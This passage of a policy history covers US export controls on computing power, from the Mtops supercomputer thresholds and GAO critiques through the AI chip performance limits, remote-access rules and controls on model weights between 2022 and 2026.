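In December 2000, GAO reported that people had combined readily available, uncontrolled parts into clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops, when the tier 3 threshold was 28,000. It concluded that the control system was ineffective. A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported the 70,000 figure in May 1999, two months before Clinton set the civilian threshold at 12,300. The figure is only a rough guide to useful power. GAO warned against multiplying one computer's rating by the number in the cluster,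 because this ignores the time the computers spend distributing tasks and exchanging results.

Scientists in tier 3 countries were already building clusters, including one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre in India. An Indian computer facility on the Commerce Department's list of buyers linked to weapons programs advertised its own cluster design.

Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, stressed that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A computer center has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data among processors, disks and archives. Supercomputer manufacturers supply software that does this automatically, while the owner of a homemade cluster has to do it by hand. Livermore's analysts thought China and India would have less trouble with this than the United States, because they had plenty of cheap skilled labor.

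A threshold could still limit access to computers for battlefield systems and for problems that cannot be divided into parts, if those uses needed a specialized supercomputer. Industry experts told GAO that the total market for such supercomputers was about 300 machines a year, few enough to track.

U.S. officials never agreed on how much clusters mattered. In October 2001 a Defense study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of vendors' machines and should not justify removing controls on every class of high-performance computer. Officials in two other Defense offices thought countries of concern could already build clusters above 190,000 Mtops, but the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed. The State Department told GAO that Los Alamos and Livermore were moving to clusters, and that the vast majority of weapons applications would run on uncontrolled computers, perhaps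 slightly more slowly.

In 2000 GAO had called the controls ineffective because of clusters, but in 2002 it objected to the 190,000 Mtops threshold partly because clusters were slow and hard to run. Commerce responded by quoting the earlier report. GAO answered that clustering still had drawbacks, and that the higher threshold let countries of concern avoid them by buying a finished machine. This answer is reasonable, but neither GAO nor the departments cited an estimate of how large those drawbacks were.

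### What the President's reports left out

Officials conceded in the 1999 report that computers at every performance level had military uses. They did not assess how the newly decontrolled computers might help a foreign military, and instead discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry. Defense and Commerce told GAO that the industry's health was the most serious security issue because the American military depended on a leading domestic industry. GAO agreed that the industry's health mattered but replied that the law required a different assessment.

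The same review recommended that Commerce define "widely available" and "controllability," the two ideas the new thresholds were based on. Commerce answered that the terms required judgment. Three years later, neither the President's report nor the regulations defined "widely available."

For the two increases in 2000, officials relied on the 1998 Stanford study for information about military uses. The study listed 172 military applications that Americans had run on computers of up to 28,000 Mtops, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000 Mtops, the range that the August increase freed. GAO found only 22 applications in the August report. The Stanford count is based on the computers people had used, which may have been more powerful than the applications required.

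The reports' treatment of foreign users had a more serious fault. Officials wrote that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries were unlikely to put the computers to effective military use, citing the 1998 study as their basis. Yet that study had been unable to establish which countries could use the machines. Defense replied that its examples showed military uses to be "almost ubiquitous." If so, a complete list would not have helped much in choosing a threshold. But officials did not assess what Russia and China would gain from such computers, even though they acknowledged in the same reports that both countries had the expertise to use them.

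The January 2001 increase had the same gaps and also removed the early warning that exporters' notices of tier 3 sales had given since 1998. Susan Westin of GAO told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that exporters had filed more than 3,700 notices between February 1998 and September 2000. Of these, 204 led to license applications. Commerce approved 39 with conditions, refused about 12 and returned the rest without approval. From March 2001 the notice threshold was also 85,000, so the agencies would no longer hear about sales below that level. Commerce and Defense officials thought the small number of refusals showed that the notices had been of little use. Westin said GAO could not judge this, partly because nobody had analyzed how those sales would have affected security.

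By 2002 the threshold exceeded nearly all of the American military's own computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that computers of 190,000 Mtops or less met 98 percent of the department's requirements. In the President's report, officials wrote that the machines would be of little or no value to countries without experience using them, and again left out Russia and China. Yet in April 2001 the Energy Department had reported that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 Mtops or more would significantly help China's weapons designers examine likely gaps in their nuclear program.

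The State Department admitted gaps in the analysis but said they did not change the main finding, that the government could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. The 1998 act required an assessment of the security effects even where officials believed they could do nothing about them, so the department's argument, which may well have been correct, did not excuse the omission.

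The 2002 increase also annoyed American allies. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, had agreed on a threshold of 28,000 Mtops, and several complained that the United States had gone to 190,000 alone. Commerce replied that its formal threshold was still 28,000 and that the higher figure was only a license exception. But the exception let exporters ship without applying for a license, so for them the effect was the same as a higher threshold. A stronger defense was that most members wanted to drop controls on computer hardware altogether.

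### Whether to abolish the metric

By 2000 hardly anyone defended Mtops as a measurement. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not reflect memory delays or how fast data moved inside the machine. At a meeting in December 1997, experts from government, industry and universities had found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

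Two reports in 2001 recommended abandoning Mtops controls. In the first, dated February 2, Pentagon officials wrote that buyers could easily get around the controls by late 1999, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). McLoughlin and Fergusson credit this report to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department. The report proposed instead to protect the specialized software that national security work requires. The second report, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argued that no single number could measure computing power once people got it from networks as well as individual machines. The CSIS president, former deputy defense secretary John Hamre, also wanted to control software. "You can't develop a next-generation military fighter with commercial code," he said, according to Washington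 Technology's *Study* (2002).

Controlling software instead of hardware made sense, because American and Russian specialists had found in 1994 that software was the hard part of building a large parallel computer. But most of the officials and industry experts GAO consulted thought that secrecy rules, export controls or commercial owners already protected all the software that could be protected. The Pentagon was only beginning to study programs that would run on only one type of machine or destroy themselves if tampered with, so abolishing the hardware control would have meant relying on a replacement that nobody had yet designed.

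The computer industry used GAO's findings to argue for abolishing the controls. *What Experts Say*, by the industry coalition CCRE, quoted GAO's statements that the current system was ineffective and the metric outdated. When Thompson asked Westin whether it followed that there should be no control, she said it definitely did not.

Those who wanted to keep Mtops argued that it put every type of computer on one scale, that officials could raise the threshold as technology improved, and that an imperfect measure was better than none. Thompson asked why the government still refused to sell computers to Syria and Libya if hardware could not be controlled. His objection is partly persuasive, but a government may refuse to supply an enemy even when the refusal achieves little.

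The proposed substitutes also had problems. Counting processors would have spared officials from revising the threshold each time chips got faster, but the industry could not agree on what counted as a processor. A computer's rating on a standard test program changed with its operating system. Another proposal would have required licenses only for computers fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful, but like the indexing plans of 1988 and 1991, it took no account of what a foreign military could do with the machine.

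Mtops also remained in use because it was written into the 1998 act. Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending the computer controls but had to keep them while the law required them. That December the European Union proposed removing the Mtops threshold from the Wassenaar list, and American officials refused, citing the same law. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

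### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Wassenaar members replaced the Mtops formula in December 2005, and President Bush adopted the new formula and a new threshold in February 2006. By then an ordinary desktop could exceed the 1996 civilian threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long:

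APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak rate of one processor in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations a second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is measured in weighted teraflops.

In a server with 32 processors like the first Itanium, each processor completes four operations per cycle at 800 million cycles a second, so its R is 4 × 0.0008, or 0.0032 teraflops. Since these are not vector processors, each contributes 0.3 × 0.0032, or 0.00096, and the server's APP is 32 times that, about 0.03 weighted teraflops. With vector processors of the same speed, it would be about 0.09.

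The new formula, APP, is simpler than CTP because it drops the adjustments for word length and for the connections between processors. Its weights make traditional vector supercomputers more likely to be controlled, and Pentagon officials had identified these in 2000 as the machines that clusters could not fully replace. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that a similar measure, adjusted gigaflops, had the same faults as Mtops, would favor some manufacturers over others and would be unacceptable to the Wassenaar partners. APP did not solve the problem of clusters, since buyers could still join machines that fell below the threshold.

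GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report had again failed to fully address the act's three requirements.

The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, about 24 times the rating of the 32-processor server. The Wassenaar members have since raised their threshold repeatedly. By 2018 it was 29 weighted teraflops. A computer without vector processors reaches that level at about 97 teraflops, slightly more than the record of 92 teraflops that IBM set in January 2005. A later revision raised the threshold to 70 weighted teraflops.

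## Performance limits on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The Wassenaar members were still raising their threshold for computers when American officials set a separate limit for the chips that train AI models. The Americans did not intend to raise their limit as chips improved. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the change in September 2022 (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had kept to a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible."

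Unlike a limit that rises with the market, a fixed limit is meant to hold the buyer at one level while the American lead grows. Each year, it also costs American companies more sales and gives the buyer more reason to make its own chips.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Commerce issued the first chip rule three weeks after the speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to improve nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Exporters now needed a license to send high-performance chips to China, and officials would ordinarily refuse to grant one.

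Officials based the control on regional stability, a foreign policy ground, so a chipmaker could not use the foreign availability procedure to force an end to it.

The 2022 limit covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, the level given in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the controlled A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

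A year later, officials had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as the controlled ones for training AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old limit with limits based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The new limits did not depend on the data-exchange rate.

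| To send a data-center chip to China, the exporter must | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Get a license | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Get a license | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notify the Bureau, which has 25 days to object | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Notify the Bureau, which has 25 days to object | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips for ordinary desktop computers were exempt from these limits if they rated below 4,800. The Bureau also extended the license requirement to several more groups of countries, partly because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

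### How officials rate a chip

TPP counts multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. AI models do most of their work this way. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. The formula includes the factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its rating is the highest result the formula gives for any of those lengths.

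Nvidia's H100, its leading chip when the 2023 rule came out, can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second as manufacturers count them, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the license limit.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the limits. It performs at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16, or 2,368. The chip measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9. No row of the table covers the H20, because its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is below 3.2.

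The Bureau added the density measure to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, much as earlier buyers had clustered computers that each fell below the threshold. If a designer divides an 800-square-millimeter chip rated 4,800 into three equal chips, each is rated 1,600 on about 267 square millimeters. The density is still 6, so each chip still needs a license. To escape the limit, the designer has to lower the performance per square millimeter, which means the buyer needs more silicon for the same work. Buyers can still combine weak chips, but they need about seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, and the chips lose time exchanging data.

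Like Mtops, TPP does not measure how fast a chip can reach its memory. The H20 moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second to and from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. When a trained model produces text, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so the H20 was better at running models than its TPP implied. This omission is becoming more serious. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

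### Why the limit stayed at 4,800

The chip rules did not schedule any increases in the limit, and Congress had repealed the 1979 Act's indexing provision in 2018. When commenters asked for regular reviews, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised them, but with the aim of making the controls more effective. In April 2025, Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* still listed the limit as 4,800.

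If officials had raised the TPP limit at the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, it would have gone from 4,800 in October 2022 to about 23,000 by January 2026. Because it stayed fixed, it became stricter each year relative to the market, as Sullivan intended, while the older threshold for whole computers kept rising. The two limits could diverge because TPP rates a single chip and, unlike Adjusted Peak Performance, counts operations on the shorter numbers that AI models use.

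### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration tightened this policy before loosening it. In April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published limits. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that could access memory or exchange data as fast as the H20, speeds that TPP does not measure. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

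Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the July reversal by saying China would get only America's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His reasoning was close to the sliding scale Sullivan had rejected, but it added a commercial purpose.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is nearly seven times that of the H20, and it has faster memory than either chip.

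Commerce changed its licensing policy on January 15, 2026, with a rule in the Federal Register (2026). Exporters still need a license for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. But if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials now decide case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit just above an existing product. The new limit is close to the 23,000 that indexing would have produced, although officials did not cite indexing as a reason.

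The exporter has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from chips meant for them;
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Officials still apply a presumption of denial to license applications for a Chinese company's sites outside China, so the company may have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

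Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. "Uncontrolled" is a loose term here, because every H200 exported to China still needs a license. But if officials approve the applications, most of the lead that the fixed limit had built up will disappear.

### Whether Huawei already supplied the market

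Commerce explained the January rule as a way to preserve American leadership in AI. It did not find that China could get comparable chips elsewhere, but supporters of the sales had argued this for months. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He called the controls a failure. On this view, the controls no longer deny China computing power. They give Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a protected market and the revenue to improve its products, while Chinese developers learn to write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's.

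Huang's argument deserves a serious answer, even though he had an obvious interest in making it. The Bureau justified the controls in 2023 by saying they covered "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make. If China now makes them, that justification is weaker. Part 768 also counts a country's own production toward foreign availability, as the 2015 decision on Chinese etching machines showed.

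Market share is poor evidence of comparable quality, however, because Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips. A customer who prefers a Huawei chip to the H20 might still prefer the H200 to both. Performance figures are more useful:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3,200 |
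| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |

The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, had five times the H20's rating and about three-quarters of the H200's. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones and that it made up the difference by linking them in clusters. Huawei's 384-chip system could do more arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip system, but used about four times the power. The legal test also considers function and maintainability, which favor Nvidia because developers have written a lot of AI software for its chips. The 910C was therefore a plausible substitute for the H20, but probably not for the H200.

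Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia had sold about a million H20s in 2024. If all 200,000 Huawei chips were 910Cs, their combined TPP would be about 2.4 billion, the same as that of the million H20s, but their combined memory bandwidth would be less than a fifth as large. Huawei could therefore have replaced the H20s far more easily for training models than for running them.

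H200 sales are harder for supporters to defend. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, the January rule would allow exports of up to 500,000 to China, with more than three times the combined TPP of Huawei's 2025 output. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei was aiming to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would nearly match the combined TPP of those H200s.

The legal definition of sufficient quantity helps the case for sales because it depends on what the Chinese military needs, and an army with first claim on 200,000 chips a year might have enough. But the 2022 controls tried to limit the supply to the whole country, because officials argued that China had merged its civilian and military research so thoroughly that they could not tell which chips would serve which purpose.

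Opponents of the sales judged Huawei by that wider standard. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 2 percent by 2027. A country that far behind gains a lot from each large shipment. Opponents also argued that American chips would add to Huawei's output instead of displacing it, because Beijing wants a domestic industry and can tell companies to keep buying Chinese chips. Chinese officials did discourage purchases of the H20, which supports this argument. If the argument is right, the sales would mainly give Chinese developers more computing power, without depriving Huawei of revenue or making China dependent on Nvidia.

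Chinese developers have also described the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Huawei was not yet making the 910C in large numbers when he said this, but his statement is still better evidence of a shortage than market share is of adequate supply.

The opponents' case is weaker over the long run because a shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to invest in domestic chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2023 that its controls might create openings for Chinese suppliers. On the 2025 figures, though, Huawei's supply was a reasonable argument for selling the H20 for training but a poor one for selling the H200.

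### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The license requirement applied to shipments of chips, not to their use over the internet, so a Chinese company that could not import an H200 could rent time on one in Malaysia. The Bureau had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. By October 2023 the Bureau was worried that China would use rented computers to get around the chip controls, and it asked for comments on what to do, but it did not close the gap for another three years.

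The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement also covers service to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents and to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. Officials decide applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

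A volume is significant if it totals more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that officials combine the TPP of data centers that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. An operator that begins serving Chinese customers above this level after buying its chips also needs a license. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

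Officials also imposed a license requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where they saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers file reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the Bureau issue a rule written by someone else.

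The 12 million threshold partly solves the problem that made Mtops unworkable, because officials now add up all the chips serving Chinese customers at a site. The 2022 rule had already restricted supplies for any Chinese supercomputer above 100 petaflops, or 100,000 teraflops, of 64-bit arithmetic. But one commenter warned that an owner could quietly upgrade a smaller machine past that level, just as buyers in the 1990s could add processors. Rented chips are easier to control in this respect because the operator keeps the machine, knows how much capacity each customer uses and can cut off access.

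A Chinese company might still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. Training one large model across those sites would be slow, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. The work of running a finished model for many users can be split among sites almost as easily as codebreaking, so the threshold hinders it less. The license requirement also depends on what the supplier knows about the customer, as it did for military buyers under the 1996 computer rule, and a front company could hide its Chinese parent from the supplier.

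## Government controls on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The Commerce Department extended export licensing from AI chips to the weights of the most advanced closed models in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access instead. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply.

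Officials focused on weights because these are hard to produce and easy to copy. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and several months. But anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and can more easily remove its safeguards. Officials wrote that it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading worldwide after even one diversion.

### A threshold based on training

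The rule required a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. Officials treated the amount of training as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if any appeared. For a simple network, they counted operations this way:

operations = 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. For each piece, the computer performs about two operations per weight to produce an answer and four more to work out how to correct the weights. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, takes 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a little under half the 10²⁶ threshold. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion pieces of text, takes 1.2 × 10²⁶, so its weights would need a license.

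A developer might try to stay below the threshold by training a small model on text generated by a larger one. If more than 10 percent of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the small model's total. If the larger model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10²⁶ partly because, it wrote, weaker models were already stored around the world and "available from foreign sources," so controlling them would be ineffective. The Bureau used the reasoning of a foreign availability finding but did not make a formal one. It named no foreign models and compared none with American ones. It was not required to, because it based the control, like the chip limits, on regional stability, which the formal test does not cover.

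The license requirement applied worldwide, but with a broad exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could receive the weights without a license if they met security standards and kept the weights out of Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, such as China. Officials would by default refuse licenses to companies based anywhere else, including Poland, Israel and India. The Bureau also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips subject to American rules.

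These controls did not restrict the use of models over the internet. A company in Warsaw needed a license to receive the weights of a controlled model, but it could still send the model questions without one.

### The exemption for published models

Open-weight models were exempt regardless of size. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. For example, small research groups could study the safety of published models, and small companies had used them to build leading translation tools. Officials said they would keep watching for risks that might justify action later.

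The exemption applied to the act of publishing as well as to models already published. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, includes security guidelines for data centers, with a clause providing that nothing in them would prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code." A developer therefore needed a license to send its weights to a company in Warsaw, but not to post them publicly. Developers kept the strongest weights private because of their commercial interest in selling access and whatever safety tests they applied to their own releases.

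Closed models also benefited from what others published. Under a note to the control, a closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model. The comparison used an average of common benchmarks and assumed the most efficient published training methods. If P is the number of operations needed to match the best published model, then:

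effective threshold = the greater of 10²⁶ and P

If a company published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold for closed models would rise to that number the same day, without any decision by officials. If better training methods later halved the operations needed, the threshold would stay the same, because the note did not let P fall as methods improved. *The Parting Blow*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also explained that the threshold could move with the most advanced published model.

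The allowance for modified models rose too. A developer could take published weights, train them further and keep the result private without a license if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of P, whichever was higher. In the example, the limit would rise from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The Bureau justified this by arguing that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. That argument is persuasive, and the evidence for each increase would have been much firmer than the sales forecasts behind the computer thresholds, since anyone could download and test the published model. But the rule compared models by the number of operations used to train them rather than by their abilities, and the Bureau had observed that closed developers' secret methods got more ability out of the same amount of computing. A closed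 model could therefore fall below the effective threshold and still be better than anything published, and so worth stealing.

The threshold also followed availability anywhere in the world, including in the United States, rather than foreign availability alone. An American company could therefore raise it by publishing its own model, which would free its competitors' closed models for export.

Officials never had to calculate P, because on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation." It told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 and confirmed that the government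 had never enforced it.

### The June 2026 letters

The next control on AI models came in a private letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on June 12, 2026 to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, shortly after the company released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau uses to tell one company that it needs a license for something the published rules may not cover. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The 2025 rule had exempted foreign staff of companies based in the United States and partner countries.

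Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg reported the next day in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says the letter raised a concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both can be right, since Lutnick could name a danger without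 offering evidence that these two models created it.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he exempted a list of trusted organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick then withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, again citing diversion risks. The models returned on July 1.

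The letter went further than the 2025 rule by restricting use of the models, and it is doubtful that this restriction was lawful. Under the export regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, and that the Bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that a rival can question a model millions of times and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. On balance, the essay's reading is stronger, because distillation produces a new model rather than a copy of the weights, and because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program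 as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, to justify an order covering foreigners from every country. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent standard for when to use it.

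### Whether officials tested for availability

No public account of the June decisions mentions an availability test. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." He also testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and that such letters did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. When Lutnick relaxed the order, he cited diversion risks, which concern whether approved users would pass the models on. Those risks relate to controllability, not to whether a foreign army could get a comparable model elsewhere.

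Lutnick's letter also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that covers emerging technologies. That section requires officials who identify such technologies to consider their development in foreign countries and how well controls would limit their spread.

An availability test in June would probably have supported the order, at least for hacking, the danger that reportedly prompted it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the best evidence, a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessors compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models whose safeguards they had switched off.

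| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program through a known flaw, 41 tasks | 0 | about 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 had a higher overall score on the first test than any earlier open-weight model, and Moonshot did not post its weights until July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The open-weight alternatives available in June were therefore weaker still. The assessment did not cover closed foreign models, which would also have counted under the legal test.

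By August, an open model could substitute for the best American models if a buyer only needed to break into a weakly defended company and could make repeated attempts, but there was still no open substitute for turning software flaws into working attacks.

### Why published information is exempt

The export regulations do not apply to most published software and technology, partly because a license requirement cannot withdraw information that anyone can already read. The other reason is constitutional. Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion as incorporating the First Amendment's protection for the free exchange of information into the regulations.

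Under the exclusion, once a developer posts model weights for anyone to download, neither the developer nor the people who copy them need an export license. The exemption in the 2025 rule was therefore partly a choice and partly a restatement of existing law. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion against the June letter. That argument seems unlikely to work for the models themselves, because nobody outside the company could download the weights, even though many people had used the models.

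The exclusion is only a regulation, and Commerce has narrowed it before. Encryption software posed a similar problem in the 1990s because it was useful to foreign governments and anyone could copy it. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. When President Clinton moved most encryption to Commerce's control list in 1996, he stated in his order that the software was controlled for what it did, not for any information it conveyed. Commerce then denied encryption software the usual exemption for published material. An exporter could mail a printed book of encryption code abroad without a license but needed one to send the same code on a disk. Volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP and rebuilt the program. In January 2000, Commerce largely gave up these restrictions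 and let people post encryption source code if they notified the government.

The history of encryption suggests that a government can withdraw the exclusion for one kind of software, but that doing so achieves little once copies are circulating. Unpublished weights are easier to protect than encryption was, because a foreign programmer could write good encryption from published mathematics, while a foreign developer must pay to train a model that matches an advanced one.

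### What remains to control after publication

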